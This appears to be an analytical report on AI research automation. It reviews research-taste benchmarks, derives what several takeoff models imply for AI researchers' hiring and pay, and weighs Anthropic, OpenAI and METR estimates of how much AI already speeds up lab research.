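In their 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland suggested that labs might train an AI's research taste by having it predict the results of experiments before running them. The AI could then skip experiments whose results it can reliably predict.

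*TasteVal* tests this skill on 1,173 completed experiments from four tasks. The simplest prediction of an experiment's score is the previous experiment's score. The best models have closed about half the gap between that method's accuracy and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. At the recent pace, they would close 90 percent of the gap by October 2030. This improvement is much slower than the growth in the compute multiplier, so better prediction probably explains only part of that growth.

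More thinking may also help. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It then used compute 1.38 times as efficiently, at 53 percent higher cost, though the 95 percent interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no improvement. If the gain is real, a lab can substitute inference compute for some research taste, which weakens the Radford argument on problems like these.

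The AI models showed less taste on a harder version of four tasks, in which they didn't know how their work would be scored and could not see their scores along the way. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts did not attempt this version, so their performance might have fallen just as much.

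### What TasteVal would do to the forecasts

AI models' research taste, as measured by *TasteVal*, has doubled with every 4.6-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index since December 2025. If the index rose 15 points a year, taste would grow almost tenfold annually, compared with about fourfold under Kokotajlo's August settings. Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster rate into Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model.

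| Result | Kokotajlo's settings | With the *TasteVal* rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that better taste alone sustains an explosion | 51% | 88% |
| Median date for superintelligence | Mid-2030 | Late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that a trend less than a year old will continue and that it carries over from one chip to frontier research. It also assumes that skill at choosing problems improves just as fast, which seems the least safe assumption because the test doesn't measure that skill.

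They also added taste to Cunningham and colleagues' calculation of when AI progress becomes self-sustaining. If AI runs the whole lab, progress becomes self-sustaining across most of the plausible range for the return to higher-quality researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, this happens only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending. By this calculation, even rapidly improving taste might not make progress self-sustaining while people remain a large part of the research budget.

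### Judging proposals before anyone runs them

*TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to test AI's research taste, distinguishes strategic taste, which is knowing which research directions to pursue, from tactical taste, which is knowing how to pursue them, including how to design experiments and interpret their results. *TasteVal* tests only tactical taste.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to strategic taste. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. AI models had to predict which of two proposals the researchers preferred.

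Before discussion, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues raised this to 68 percent by counting only revised judgments that researchers were highly confident in. They then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often each proposal could appear. For the 92 remaining pairs, they estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the chosen answer 77 percent of the time.

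The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs. Nearly all the others were too close to chance to show any skill, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

The models failed partly because they often judged a proposal by how well it answered the question that had prompted it. They and the researchers had the same instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models improved by 17 percentage points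 on those 18 pairs. Better instructions or training could probably fix much of this without any improvement in deeper judgment.

In another test, AI did better against individual researchers. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a personal blog post, describes an Anthropic study of real research sessions. Judges preferred Claude Opus 4.7's proposed next step to the human researcher's in 50 percent of cases, and Claude Mythos's in 60 percent. This evidence is secondhand, and the steps judges prefer may not work better in practice.

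### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the regular work of Epoch AI's employees, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The top-scoring models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

A month later, Hong (2026) reported results for six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard for an employee on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

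These tasks cover much more than taste, so a low grade may reflect a badly made chart as easily as a poor choice of question. But Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points apart on this real work despite being roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is a reason for caution about forecasts that infer taste from that index.

### Why the tests disagree

The results range from better than the best expert to no better than a coin toss, partly because the tests ask for different things.

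| Test | What AI has to do | How the test judges it | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TasteVal* | Choose a series of experiments on a given problem | Compute needed to match the best expert's result | 2.3 times as efficient as the expert |
| *TASTE* | Choose the better of two safety proposals | Agreement with experienced researchers | 60%, compared with 77% for people |
| Epoch AI's trial | Produce finished work | The standard expected of an employee | 82%, with no task fully up to standard |

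Feedback probably explains much of the difference. On *TasteVal*, AI learns within minutes whether an idea worked and can correct a poor choice with the next experiment, while on *TASTE* it makes one judgment and runs no experiments. The harder version of *TasteVal* falls between the two, and taste dropped by about half there. But Opus 5.0 still had about half the expert's efficiency, so lack of feedback cannot explain the whole gap.

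*TasteVal* scores models against what happened, while *TASTE* scores their agreement with researchers who often disagree with one another. A model with excellent judgment could therefore do badly on *TASTE* if it saw merits that the researchers missed. That probably isn't the main explanation for low scores, because reversing the order of the same two proposals changed the probabilities the models gave by as much as 25 percentage points. The models that changed most also tended to score worst.

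Epoch AI uses yet another standard, under which a researcher who gets most of a project right but misses the main finding has not done the job. On *TasteVal*, quick progress through routine improvements can outweigh that kind of mistake. Yet models showed similar weaknesses on both tests. On *TasteVal*, Fable 5.1 seldom repeated experiments to check its results, and the models Epoch AI tested settled for their first attempts.

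These differences suggest that research taste is several skills, which AI may acquire at different times, although the AI Futures Model treats taste as one number. If AI first becomes good at improving a known measure, and only later at choosing problems, a lab could stop needing people to tune training methods but still need a few to set its direction. Safety research could need people for longer than capabilities research, because success in it is often harder to score. Extra AI labor would then speed up the two kinds of research unevenly.

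## What each model implies for hiring and pay

If AI masters some research skills before others, labs should change whom they hire and how much they pay long before AI can do everything. Most takeoff models don't include wages, so this section derives the implications below from their equations. The forecasters themselves did not make most of these predictions.

The models' equations bear on pay through the marginal product of a researcher, the extra research from hiring one more. AI can raise or lower it. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025), an economic model of the market for academic research assistants, separates two effects. AI takes over some of an assistant's tasks, so the assistant contributes to a smaller part of each project. It also makes the assistant more likely to succeed at the remaining tasks. A professor hires more assistants if the second effect is larger and fewer if the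 first is. Takeoff models disagree about which effect is larger.

### Pay as AI learns more tasks

Tadepalli's formula for research capacity R is detailed enough to show how the balance shifts. Differentiating it with respect to the number of human researchers, L, gives

marginal product = [(1−f)R/L]^(1/σ), if f is below X/(L+X)

marginal product = 1, if f is above it

Here f is the share of research tasks AI can do, X is AI labor measured in human-researcher equivalents, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. L/(1−f) is the labor on each human-only task. When total research is large compared with that labor, the human-only tasks are the bottleneck, and one more person helps a great deal.

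Suppose AI labor equals ten times the human staff (L = 1 and X = 10), and σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's main value. A researcher's marginal product is 1 when AI can do none of the tasks, about 2.2 when it can do 30 percent, and 4.1 at 60 percent. It falls to 3.1 at 80 percent and is 1 again past 91 percent. If pay follows marginal product, pay rises and then falls before automation is complete. It falls because AI labor is spread over so many tasks that each gets little of it, and people are no longer scarcer than AI.

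More AI labor makes the peak higher and later.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labor 10 times the staff | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 4.1 | 8.2 | 9.9 |
| 80% | 3.1 | 22 | 47 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 23 | 143 |
| 95% | 1 | 12 | 205 |
| 99% | 1 | 1 | 41 |
| Peak | 4.2 at 66% | 25 at 87% | 206 at 95% |

A hundredfold difference in AI labor hardly affects what a human researcher is worth at 30 percent automation, but at 95 percent, human researchers are worth either about the same as before or 200 times as much, depending on the amount of AI labor.

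In practice, f and X rise together. Suppose AI can already do half the tasks in a lab and supplies ten times the human labor. If software improves at the rates Tadepalli estimates while staff and chips stay fixed, the marginal product rises from 3.5 to a peak of about 6.9 after 14 months, then falls to 6.0 after two years and 1.9 after five. These times assume progress continues at the recent pace, so a lab whose progress is accelerating would reach the peak and the decline sooner.

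The marginal product eventually falls because, at Tadepalli's main estimates, the human-only share of tasks shrinks slightly faster than the efficiency of AI labor grows, at continuous rates of 1.16 and 0.92 a year. If efficiency grew faster instead, the marginal product would keep rising without limit, however little work was left for people. Tadepalli's range for efficiency growth runs from 0.42 to 2.02, so his estimates don't establish which will happen.

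These figures also measure research capacity rather than progress. Because of the parallel-labor penalty λ, extra capacity speeds up progress less when the lab already has a lot of it. With λ = 0.5 and ten times as much AI labor as human labor, a researcher's contribution to the pace of progress peaks at 1.7 times its starting level, when AI can do about 55 percent of tasks. It drops below the starting level at just under 80 percent. Pay would still rise and then fall, but the increase would be much smaller than the table suggests.

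### From marginal product to salaries

The models leave out two other factors that affect salaries, the monetary value of progress to the lab and the number of other people who could do the job.

If labs are racing, and a month's lead becomes more valuable each year, pay could keep rising after researchers' marginal product has started to fall. If AI makes improvements so plentiful that one more adds little revenue, pay could fall earlier. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a general labor market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. Unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points when AI cost 70 percent of the human wage, but by 9.2 points when it cost the same as the human wage. Cheaper AI displaced fewer people because it led firms to expand, and the size of the effect depended on how strongly demand responded to lower prices. The same logic applies to a lab,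 although a lab isn't a whole labor market. If cheaper research leads a lab to do much more of it, the lab has reason to keep hiring people for the parts AI can't do.

The supply of researchers determines whether higher demand raises pay or headcount. In the example with 60 percent of tasks automated, doubling the staff lowers the marginal product from 4.1 to 2.7. A lab that could recruit freely would hire more researchers, and pay would rise less.

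Epoch AI's GATE model includes a rough estimate of this supply. In GATE, part of the extra research spending buys no extra labor. If that part goes to higher pay rather than to hiring weaker researchers, doubling the budget raises researchers' pay by 57 percent. Under that assumption, the lab in the same example would have 1.8 times the staff at 2.9 times the pay. If it could hire nobody new, pay would be 4.1 times as high.

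### What the other models imply

Davidson's 2023 model measures human research in dollars, so it can't distinguish more hiring from higher pay. It implies that spending on human researchers keeps growing throughout takeoff. In the model, people move freely to the tasks AI can't do, so nobody loses their job until AI can do nearly everything.

In METR's simple model, human-only tasks are always the bottleneck, so a researcher's value never peaks. Kwa combines labor and compute in a Cobb-Douglas formula, so people receive a constant share of research spending no matter how much AI automates. His ranges put that share between 12 and 35 percent. He assumes enough hiring to make the workforce about 14 times its 2026 size by 2035. Research output grows much faster, so output per researcher would be roughly 20 to 200 times today's level. Pay would rise by that much only if a unit of research output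 kept its value, which is unlikely when there is so much more of it.

Full substitution has the opposite effect. Once AI can replace any researcher, as in Forethought's models, a person adds no more than one AI worker does. A lab would then pay a person no more than it costs to run the AI worker that could replace them. If that cost were $100,000 a year, ten doublings of software efficiency would cut it to about $100. Pay might fall more slowly, because the price of chips would probably rise as they became more productive. Tadepalli's curve likewise ends at a marginal product of 1, where people still produce as much as they did before AI, but the lab can get the same work from AI, perhaps for very little.

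A compute bottleneck is good for researchers' pay while labs are buying chips faster than they hire, and bad for it once AI labor becomes plentiful. Suppose labor and experiment compute have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7, as in the estimate from US manufacturing. If a lab gets ten times the chips without hiring anyone, each researcher's marginal product rises 3.5-fold, slightly more than the 3.2-fold rise in the Cobb-Douglas case. If AI workers instead multiply research labor by ten on the same chips, a human researcher's marginal product falls by 86 percent, compared with 68 percent in the Cobb-Douglas case. Researchers who can make each experiment more informative are an exception, since that is equivalent to adding chips.

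In the AI Futures Model, AI replaces coders before researchers. Until AI can do all the coding, the remaining coding tasks become only modestly more valuable. If AI can do three-quarters of coding tasks and AI labor is unlimited, each engineer accounts for eight times as much coding as before. But with the equal illustrative weights used earlier, each engineer's contribution to research rises only about 1.5-fold, because experiment compute is scarce.

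Once superhuman coders arrive, coding skill alone is worth very little. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superhuman coder as an AI that codes 30 times as fast as the lab's best coder, and that the lab can run at 30 copies per human researcher with no more than 5 percent of its compute budget. A lab with 1,000 researchers and a compute budget of $5 billion a year could therefore run 30,000 copies, which would do the work of 900,000 top coders for at most $250 million a year, or about $280 per coder.

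As coding gets cheaper, the researchers who choose experiments gain, because each good choice leads to more experiments. AI's research taste then overtakes theirs, starting with the weakest researchers. Median pay should therefore start to fall while pay for the best researchers is still rising, and their pay should fall only when AI matches the best of them.

Large differences in taste can justify very high pay even without automation. In the AI Futures Model, one top researcher raises the average taste of a staff of 1,000 by 0.2 percent. At a lab that spends $5 billion a year on research compute, that gain is worth at least $10 million a year, the price of 0.2 percent more chips. If the same person instead chose everyone's experiments, the gain would be equivalent to more than tripling the compute, and could be worth more than the lab's entire compute bill. In both cases, the value of good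 taste grows with the amount of compute it directs, so top pay can rise sharply just because labs are buying more chips.

In scenarios such as *AI 2027*, the people who remain in research manage AI workers. A good manager raises the output of the whole team, so pay should depend on both skill and team size. In *AI 2027*, most of these managers would earn that pay for only a few months.

### The predictions side by side

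In each cell below, the entry before the arrow covers the years before takeoff and the entry after it covers takeoff. Where a model treats all researchers as equal, top pay follows median pay.

| Role of human researchers | Headcount | Mix of roles | Median pay | Top pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing input (Davidson, GATE) | Grows → keeps growing | No prediction → shifts to tasks AI can't do | Rises if recruits are scarce → keeps rising | Follows median |
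| Partial bottleneck (Tadepalli) | Demand begins to rise → rises, then falls | Little change → shifts to human-only tasks | Rises slowly → peaks, then falls | Follows median |
| Strict bottleneck (METR) | Doubles yearly → grows more slowly | Shifts to human-only tasks → continues to shift | Rises → keeps rising | Follows median |
| Starting point (Forethought) | No prediction → stops mattering | No prediction → no role needs a person | No prediction → falls to the cost of an AI worker | Follows median |
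| Tight compute limit | Grows with chips → little reason to hire | Favors experiment design → favors it more | Rises if chips outpace staff → falls sharply | Rises → holds up where people improve experiments |
| Coders replaced first (AI Futures Model) | Grows → engineers unneeded, then researchers | Little change → shifts from coding to choosing experiments | Rises slightly → falls once AI passes the median | Rises → falls when AI matches the best |
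| Heavy-tailed talent | A few hires matter most → even fewer matter | Favors proven researchers → favors them more | Little change → falls first | Rises with compute → falls last |
| Managers (*AI 2027*) | Grows → hiring stops | Shifts to managing AI → few managers still useful | Rises for good managers → collapses | High → very high, then collapses |

Some of these rows can be true together. A lab could have heavy-tailed talent, scarce compute, and AI that automates coding before other research work, and top pay would then rise for all three reasons.

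### Which predictions can separate the models

In nearly every row, headcount and pay can rise before takeoff because labs' budgets are growing, good researchers are scarce, and chips make them more productive. A hiring boom or a record salary is therefore weak evidence for any one model. The models that reach full automation also share an endpoint, where people's work is worth no more than AI's, but by then hiring data would be of little use to a forecaster.

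*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report how many AI researchers they have, how senior they are, and how much their performance varies, which could be estimated from salaries or compute budgets. It excludes staff who build products or work in areas such as marketing and law. The paper treats a fall in the number of researchers as a possible sign of automation. That is reasonable when automation is well advanced, but Tadepalli's formula implies that automation first raises the demand for people, so a lab could automate more than half its research while trying to hire as fast as it can.

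The same paper suggests tracking compute as a share of research spending, but this share is also hard to interpret. With ten times as much AI labor as human labor in Tadepalli's model, people's share of the combined output falls from 95 percent when AI can do 30 percent of tasks to 69 percent at 60 percent and 31 percent at 80 percent, yet each person's pay rises for most of that decline. The falling wage share in Whitfill and Wu's data was just as ambiguous, since it was consistent with the inputs being either substitutes or complements.

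Comparing groups of employees is more useful. If AI replaces coders first, engineers' pay should fall relative to that of researchers who choose experiments, and labs should stop hiring engineers while still competing for researchers. A model that treats research labor as a single quantity does not predict this difference. If research taste is heavy-tailed, the best researchers' pay should rise relative to the median for the same role. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that useful AI tools could also widen the spread of researchers' performance.

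Another test is whether pay rises or falls when a lab gets much more AI labor but few extra chips. Pay should rise if human-only tasks are the bottleneck and fall if experiments are. This is probably the cleanest test in principle, but labs keep buying chips, which raises pay in both cases. An outsider would have to separate that effect from the effect of the AI labor.

Better records would make these comparisons possible. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately. Estimates often rely on total headcount, which can rise when a lab hires salespeople.

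### Employers who expect automation

All these derivations assume that a lab pays people for what they add now. But hiring is an investment, so it also depends on how long the lab expects a person to remain useful.

If finding and training a researcher costs half a year's pay, spreading that over four years adds 12.5 percent to the annual cost of employing them. If the lab expects AI to replace them after one year, the same expense adds 50 percent. A graduate who needs two years to become productive may then not be worth hiring, even if graduates were a good investment before. A lab that foresees automation should therefore cut entry-level hiring first and prefer experienced people who can contribute immediately. It should also prefer short contracts and annual bonuses to multi-year commitments.

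Researchers who expect their skills to be valuable for only two more years have reason to demand guaranteed money up front. A large multi-year offer could therefore mean that the lab expects to need people for a long time, or that a scarce researcher made the lab share the risk that those skills will lose value.

A lab that expects automation won't always hire less. In the example where the marginal product peaks after 14 months, a researcher's value roughly doubles before it falls. A lab that expected this would recruit before its competitors bid up pay, and might keep people it didn't need yet.

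Entry-level hiring can also shrink without foresight. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) found that firms first adjusted to AI coding tools by offering fewer openings for beginners and seeking more experienced workers, rather than by dismissing people. A firm that needed less junior work that year would do the same. Detecting foresight would require seeing hiring fall for work that AI still did badly.

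Hiring data partly reflect what labs believe. For example, a lab may stop hiring engineers because it wrongly expects AI to replace them next year. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point about budgets. If a lab minimizes its costs, each input's share of spending shows how much that input contributes to research, but if the lab misjudges the contribution, the share shows only the lab's estimate.

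### Why new data may not settle the dispute

Toner and colleagues suggested watching for layoffs of junior engineers but doubted that such signs could resolve the wider disagreement. In their January 2026 report on the Georgetown workshop, they concluded that it may be impossible to tell in advance from evidence whether AI research will accelerate rapidly or level off. Participants on each side could explain away unfavorable results. When AI struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, for example, skeptics could see a limit to its general intelligence, while those expecting rapid progress could blame poor software tools. When AI automated more tasks, those expecting rapid progress could predict that this would speed up the automation of others. Skeptics could reply that the automated tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, so AI was only getting closer to the next obstacle.

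Salaries alone also can't show whether a lab is before or after the point where researchers' pay peaks. Someone who expects people to remain essential can read high salaries as proof that AI can't replace them, while someone who expects an explosion can read the same salaries as a peak before pay falls. In Tadepalli's formula, with ten times as much AI labor as human labor, a researcher's marginal product is about 3.1 both when AI can do 45 percent of tasks and when it can do 80 percent.

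Combining pay with spending could distinguish the 45 percent case from the 80 percent case, at least in this model. People account for about 86 percent of the combined value of human and AI labor in the first case and 31 percent in the second. But calculating that share requires knowing what labs spend on running AI for their own research, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on that spending.

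## How much AI already speeds up researchers at the labs

Whether researchers' value is still rising or has already peaked depends on how much of the research AI does today. OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing figures on this in 2026, and METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. Their figures differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Researcher uplift covers all of a person's research work, including planning and interpreting experiments, so it is usually smaller than coding uplift, which covers only part of the job. The progress multiplier, which applies to AI progress as a whole, is even smaller because faster researchers still share the same chips.

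### From merged code to research output

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's AI, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged in May. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it counts lines of code and ignores quality.

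In a July 2026 note, Kwa calculated what this implies for researcher uplift. Suppose researchers spent a share s of their time coding before AI, and AI helps with nothing else. If code and other work combine in a Cobb-Douglas formula, then

U = M^s

where U is researcher uplift and M is the increase in code. With M = 8 and s = 0.5, researcher uplift is 2.83.

The result barely changes with σ, which here is the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work.

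| σ | Code produced per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If σ is low, extra code is of little use without more of everything else, so researchers spend less time coding. To produce eight times the code in that time, they would need AI to make coding extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for other work. If σ is high, researchers spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up explains the same output. At σ = 0, code output could at most double, so the eightfold increase rules that case out. Kwa also thinks Anthropic's staff still spend more than 17 percent of their time coding, which would put σ above 0.5.

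The close agreement is partly a coincidence. Near σ = 1, the effect of σ on uplift is approximately

change in ln U = s(1−s) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ−1)

The middle term is zero when M = e² (about 7.4), and 8 happens to be close to that. If code output reached 20 times its old level, the same model would give an uplift of 3.4 at σ = 0.5 and 6.0 at σ = 2.

Researcher uplift depends much more on the share of time spent coding. Kwa chose one-half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. A share of 30 percent would lower the uplift to 1.9, and 70 percent would raise it to 4.3.

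### Code that adds little

AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. Allowing for this lowered Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7.

AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold, and researcher uplift is only 1.8 to 2.1. But wordiness probably doesn't explain most of the recent growth, because AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level at that point, and it then more than tripled in two quarters.

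Some of the new code is barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR use AI to make things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Researchers may also spend too much time coding because AI has made it more fun. *When AI builds itself* gives extra tools and long-postponed cleanup as examples of work that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

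Evidence from outside the labs is similar. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) describes a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang in which AI increased lines of code more than tenfold but software releases far less.

After these corrections, Kwa's central estimate is a researcher uplift of about 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Accounting for AI's help with other work raises the figure. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the original 2.83 would become 3.2.

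### Surveys and trials

Anthropic's staff give a higher figure. In March 2026, the company polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true uplift was somewhat lower. Ryan Greenblatt is more skeptical, as the title of Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests.

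METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, citing the small sample and the coarseness and framing of the questions. In its own survey, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. The two can differ, since a researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in a fraction of the usual time when the project hardly needed one. Kwa puts the average answer at a factor of around 2.

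People can also misjudge their own speed. METR's early-2025 trial randomly assigned open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower.

That result describes older AI and developers with less experience using it. METR (2026) revisited the question in February with newer data. Kokotajlo's lower bound for coding uplift, 1.04, also comes from METR. Randomized trials have also become harder to run. According to Kwa, METR could not run another because developers preferred to use AI. If the people who gain most from AI refuse to work without it, a trial of everyone else will underestimate its effect.

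Epoch AI instead estimated how long engineers' work would have taken without AI. It studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three AI models estimate the time for each accepted change. By these estimates, the share of working days on which contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work rose from 2 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 8 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

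Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. For the median change, the three models' highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. On about three-quarters of working days in the latest quarter, the output amounted to less than 12 hours of unassisted work. The coding speedup on a typical day therefore looks modest, although the engineers may also have worked on code outside this repository.

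### From research output to overall progress

To convert researcher uplift into a progress multiplier, Kwa uses a rule from Greenblatt:

progress multiplier = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

With compute unchanged, a researcher uplift of 2.83 makes progress 1.77 times as fast. This fits the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic described the acceleration as "well short" of a sustained doubling caused by AI.

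Other ways of converting researcher uplift into progress give uplift less effect. The table compares them, assuming that progress rises as a fixed power of researcher uplift. The comparison is rough because the sources don't all define progress the same way.

| Conversion | Researcher uplift needed to double progress | Progress with an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift implied if progress is 1.7 times as fast |
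|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's rule, used by Kwa | 3.5 | 1.8 times | 2.6 |
| Greenblatt's guess for Redwood Research | 5 | 1.6 times | 3.4 |
| AI Futures Model | 8 | 1.4 times | 4.9 |
| Anthropic | About 40 | 1.2 times | 17 |

Anthropic's row comes from its statement that doubling the pace would require about ten times the uplift it observed. The Greenblatt model that Tadepalli used falls between the last two rows.

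METR's assessment measures progress directly, so it provides a check on these conversions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

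*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. AI alone would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), the same figure the AI Futures Project calculated. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but experiment compute could still explain part of it, as Tadepalli suggests.

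If METR's figure of 1.7 is right, the two middle conversions imply a researcher uplift of 3.4 to 4.9, close to what Anthropic's staff reported. Anthropic's own conversion would require an uplift of 17, far above any of these estimates. Either that conversion understates the effect of faster researchers or METR's figure is too high.

The estimate could be too high. It applies to well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work may be slower. It also depends on when the acceleration began. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's estimates, from around the release of Mythos Preview, that growth became 1.86 times as fast if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it changed with the next model, Opus 4.6. Outsiders cannot resolve such questions because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration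 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic's statements have moved closer to METR's. In August 2026 it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by November, Anthropic had written in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling plausibly caused by AI. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

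### Research tasks AI completes

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often AI agents succeed without human intervention at the tasks OpenAI's researchers give them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
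| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

AI agents' success varies greatly with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models.

These percentages cover only the work researchers chose to delegate. The mix of tasks changed during the year, so some of the improvement may come from better choices about what to delegate. An Anthropic measure comes closer to a share of all the work. By August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, weighted by human working time, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude itself provided some of the ratings.

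The amount of AI labor is growing quickly. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. At that rate, a researcher would use $600,000 of AI over 250 working days, though running its own models presumably costs OpenAI less. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, compared with 3.1 in August. Running time is a poor measure of output, since an agent can spend hours on a task and fail.

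### What people still do

In a September report also titled *Research acceleration*, OpenAI states that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Very little of the text its agents produced was high-level planning. In the preceding six months, people had also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

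Anthropic similarly reports that Claude can carry out a well-specified experiment as well as a skilled person or better, but that people are better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognizing dead ends. In one AI safety project, Claude agents designed every experiment and closed 97 percent of a performance gap, compared with 23 percent for two researchers working for about a week. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

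Checking AI's work may become a larger part of researchers' jobs. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. Claude already reviews proposed code changes, and Anthropic estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

Other human work is disappearing. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help colleagues fix experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. It is becoming less clear whether ideas come from people or AI. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. AI is also improving on tests of research taste, though Anthropic's comparison of AI and human next steps used only moments when the researcher had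 taken a detour, which favors the AI.

### Where the labs stand in each model

In Davidson's model, automation begins to rival the growth of human research when AI does about a quarter of the tasks. Anthropic's figure of 26 percent suggests that the company reached this point around August 2026. METR's simple model puts the labs further along in automation. Its formula, 1/(1−f), gives a researcher uplift of 2.5 when AI can do 60 percent of the tasks. Kwa assumed that this share was 25 to 50 percent in January.

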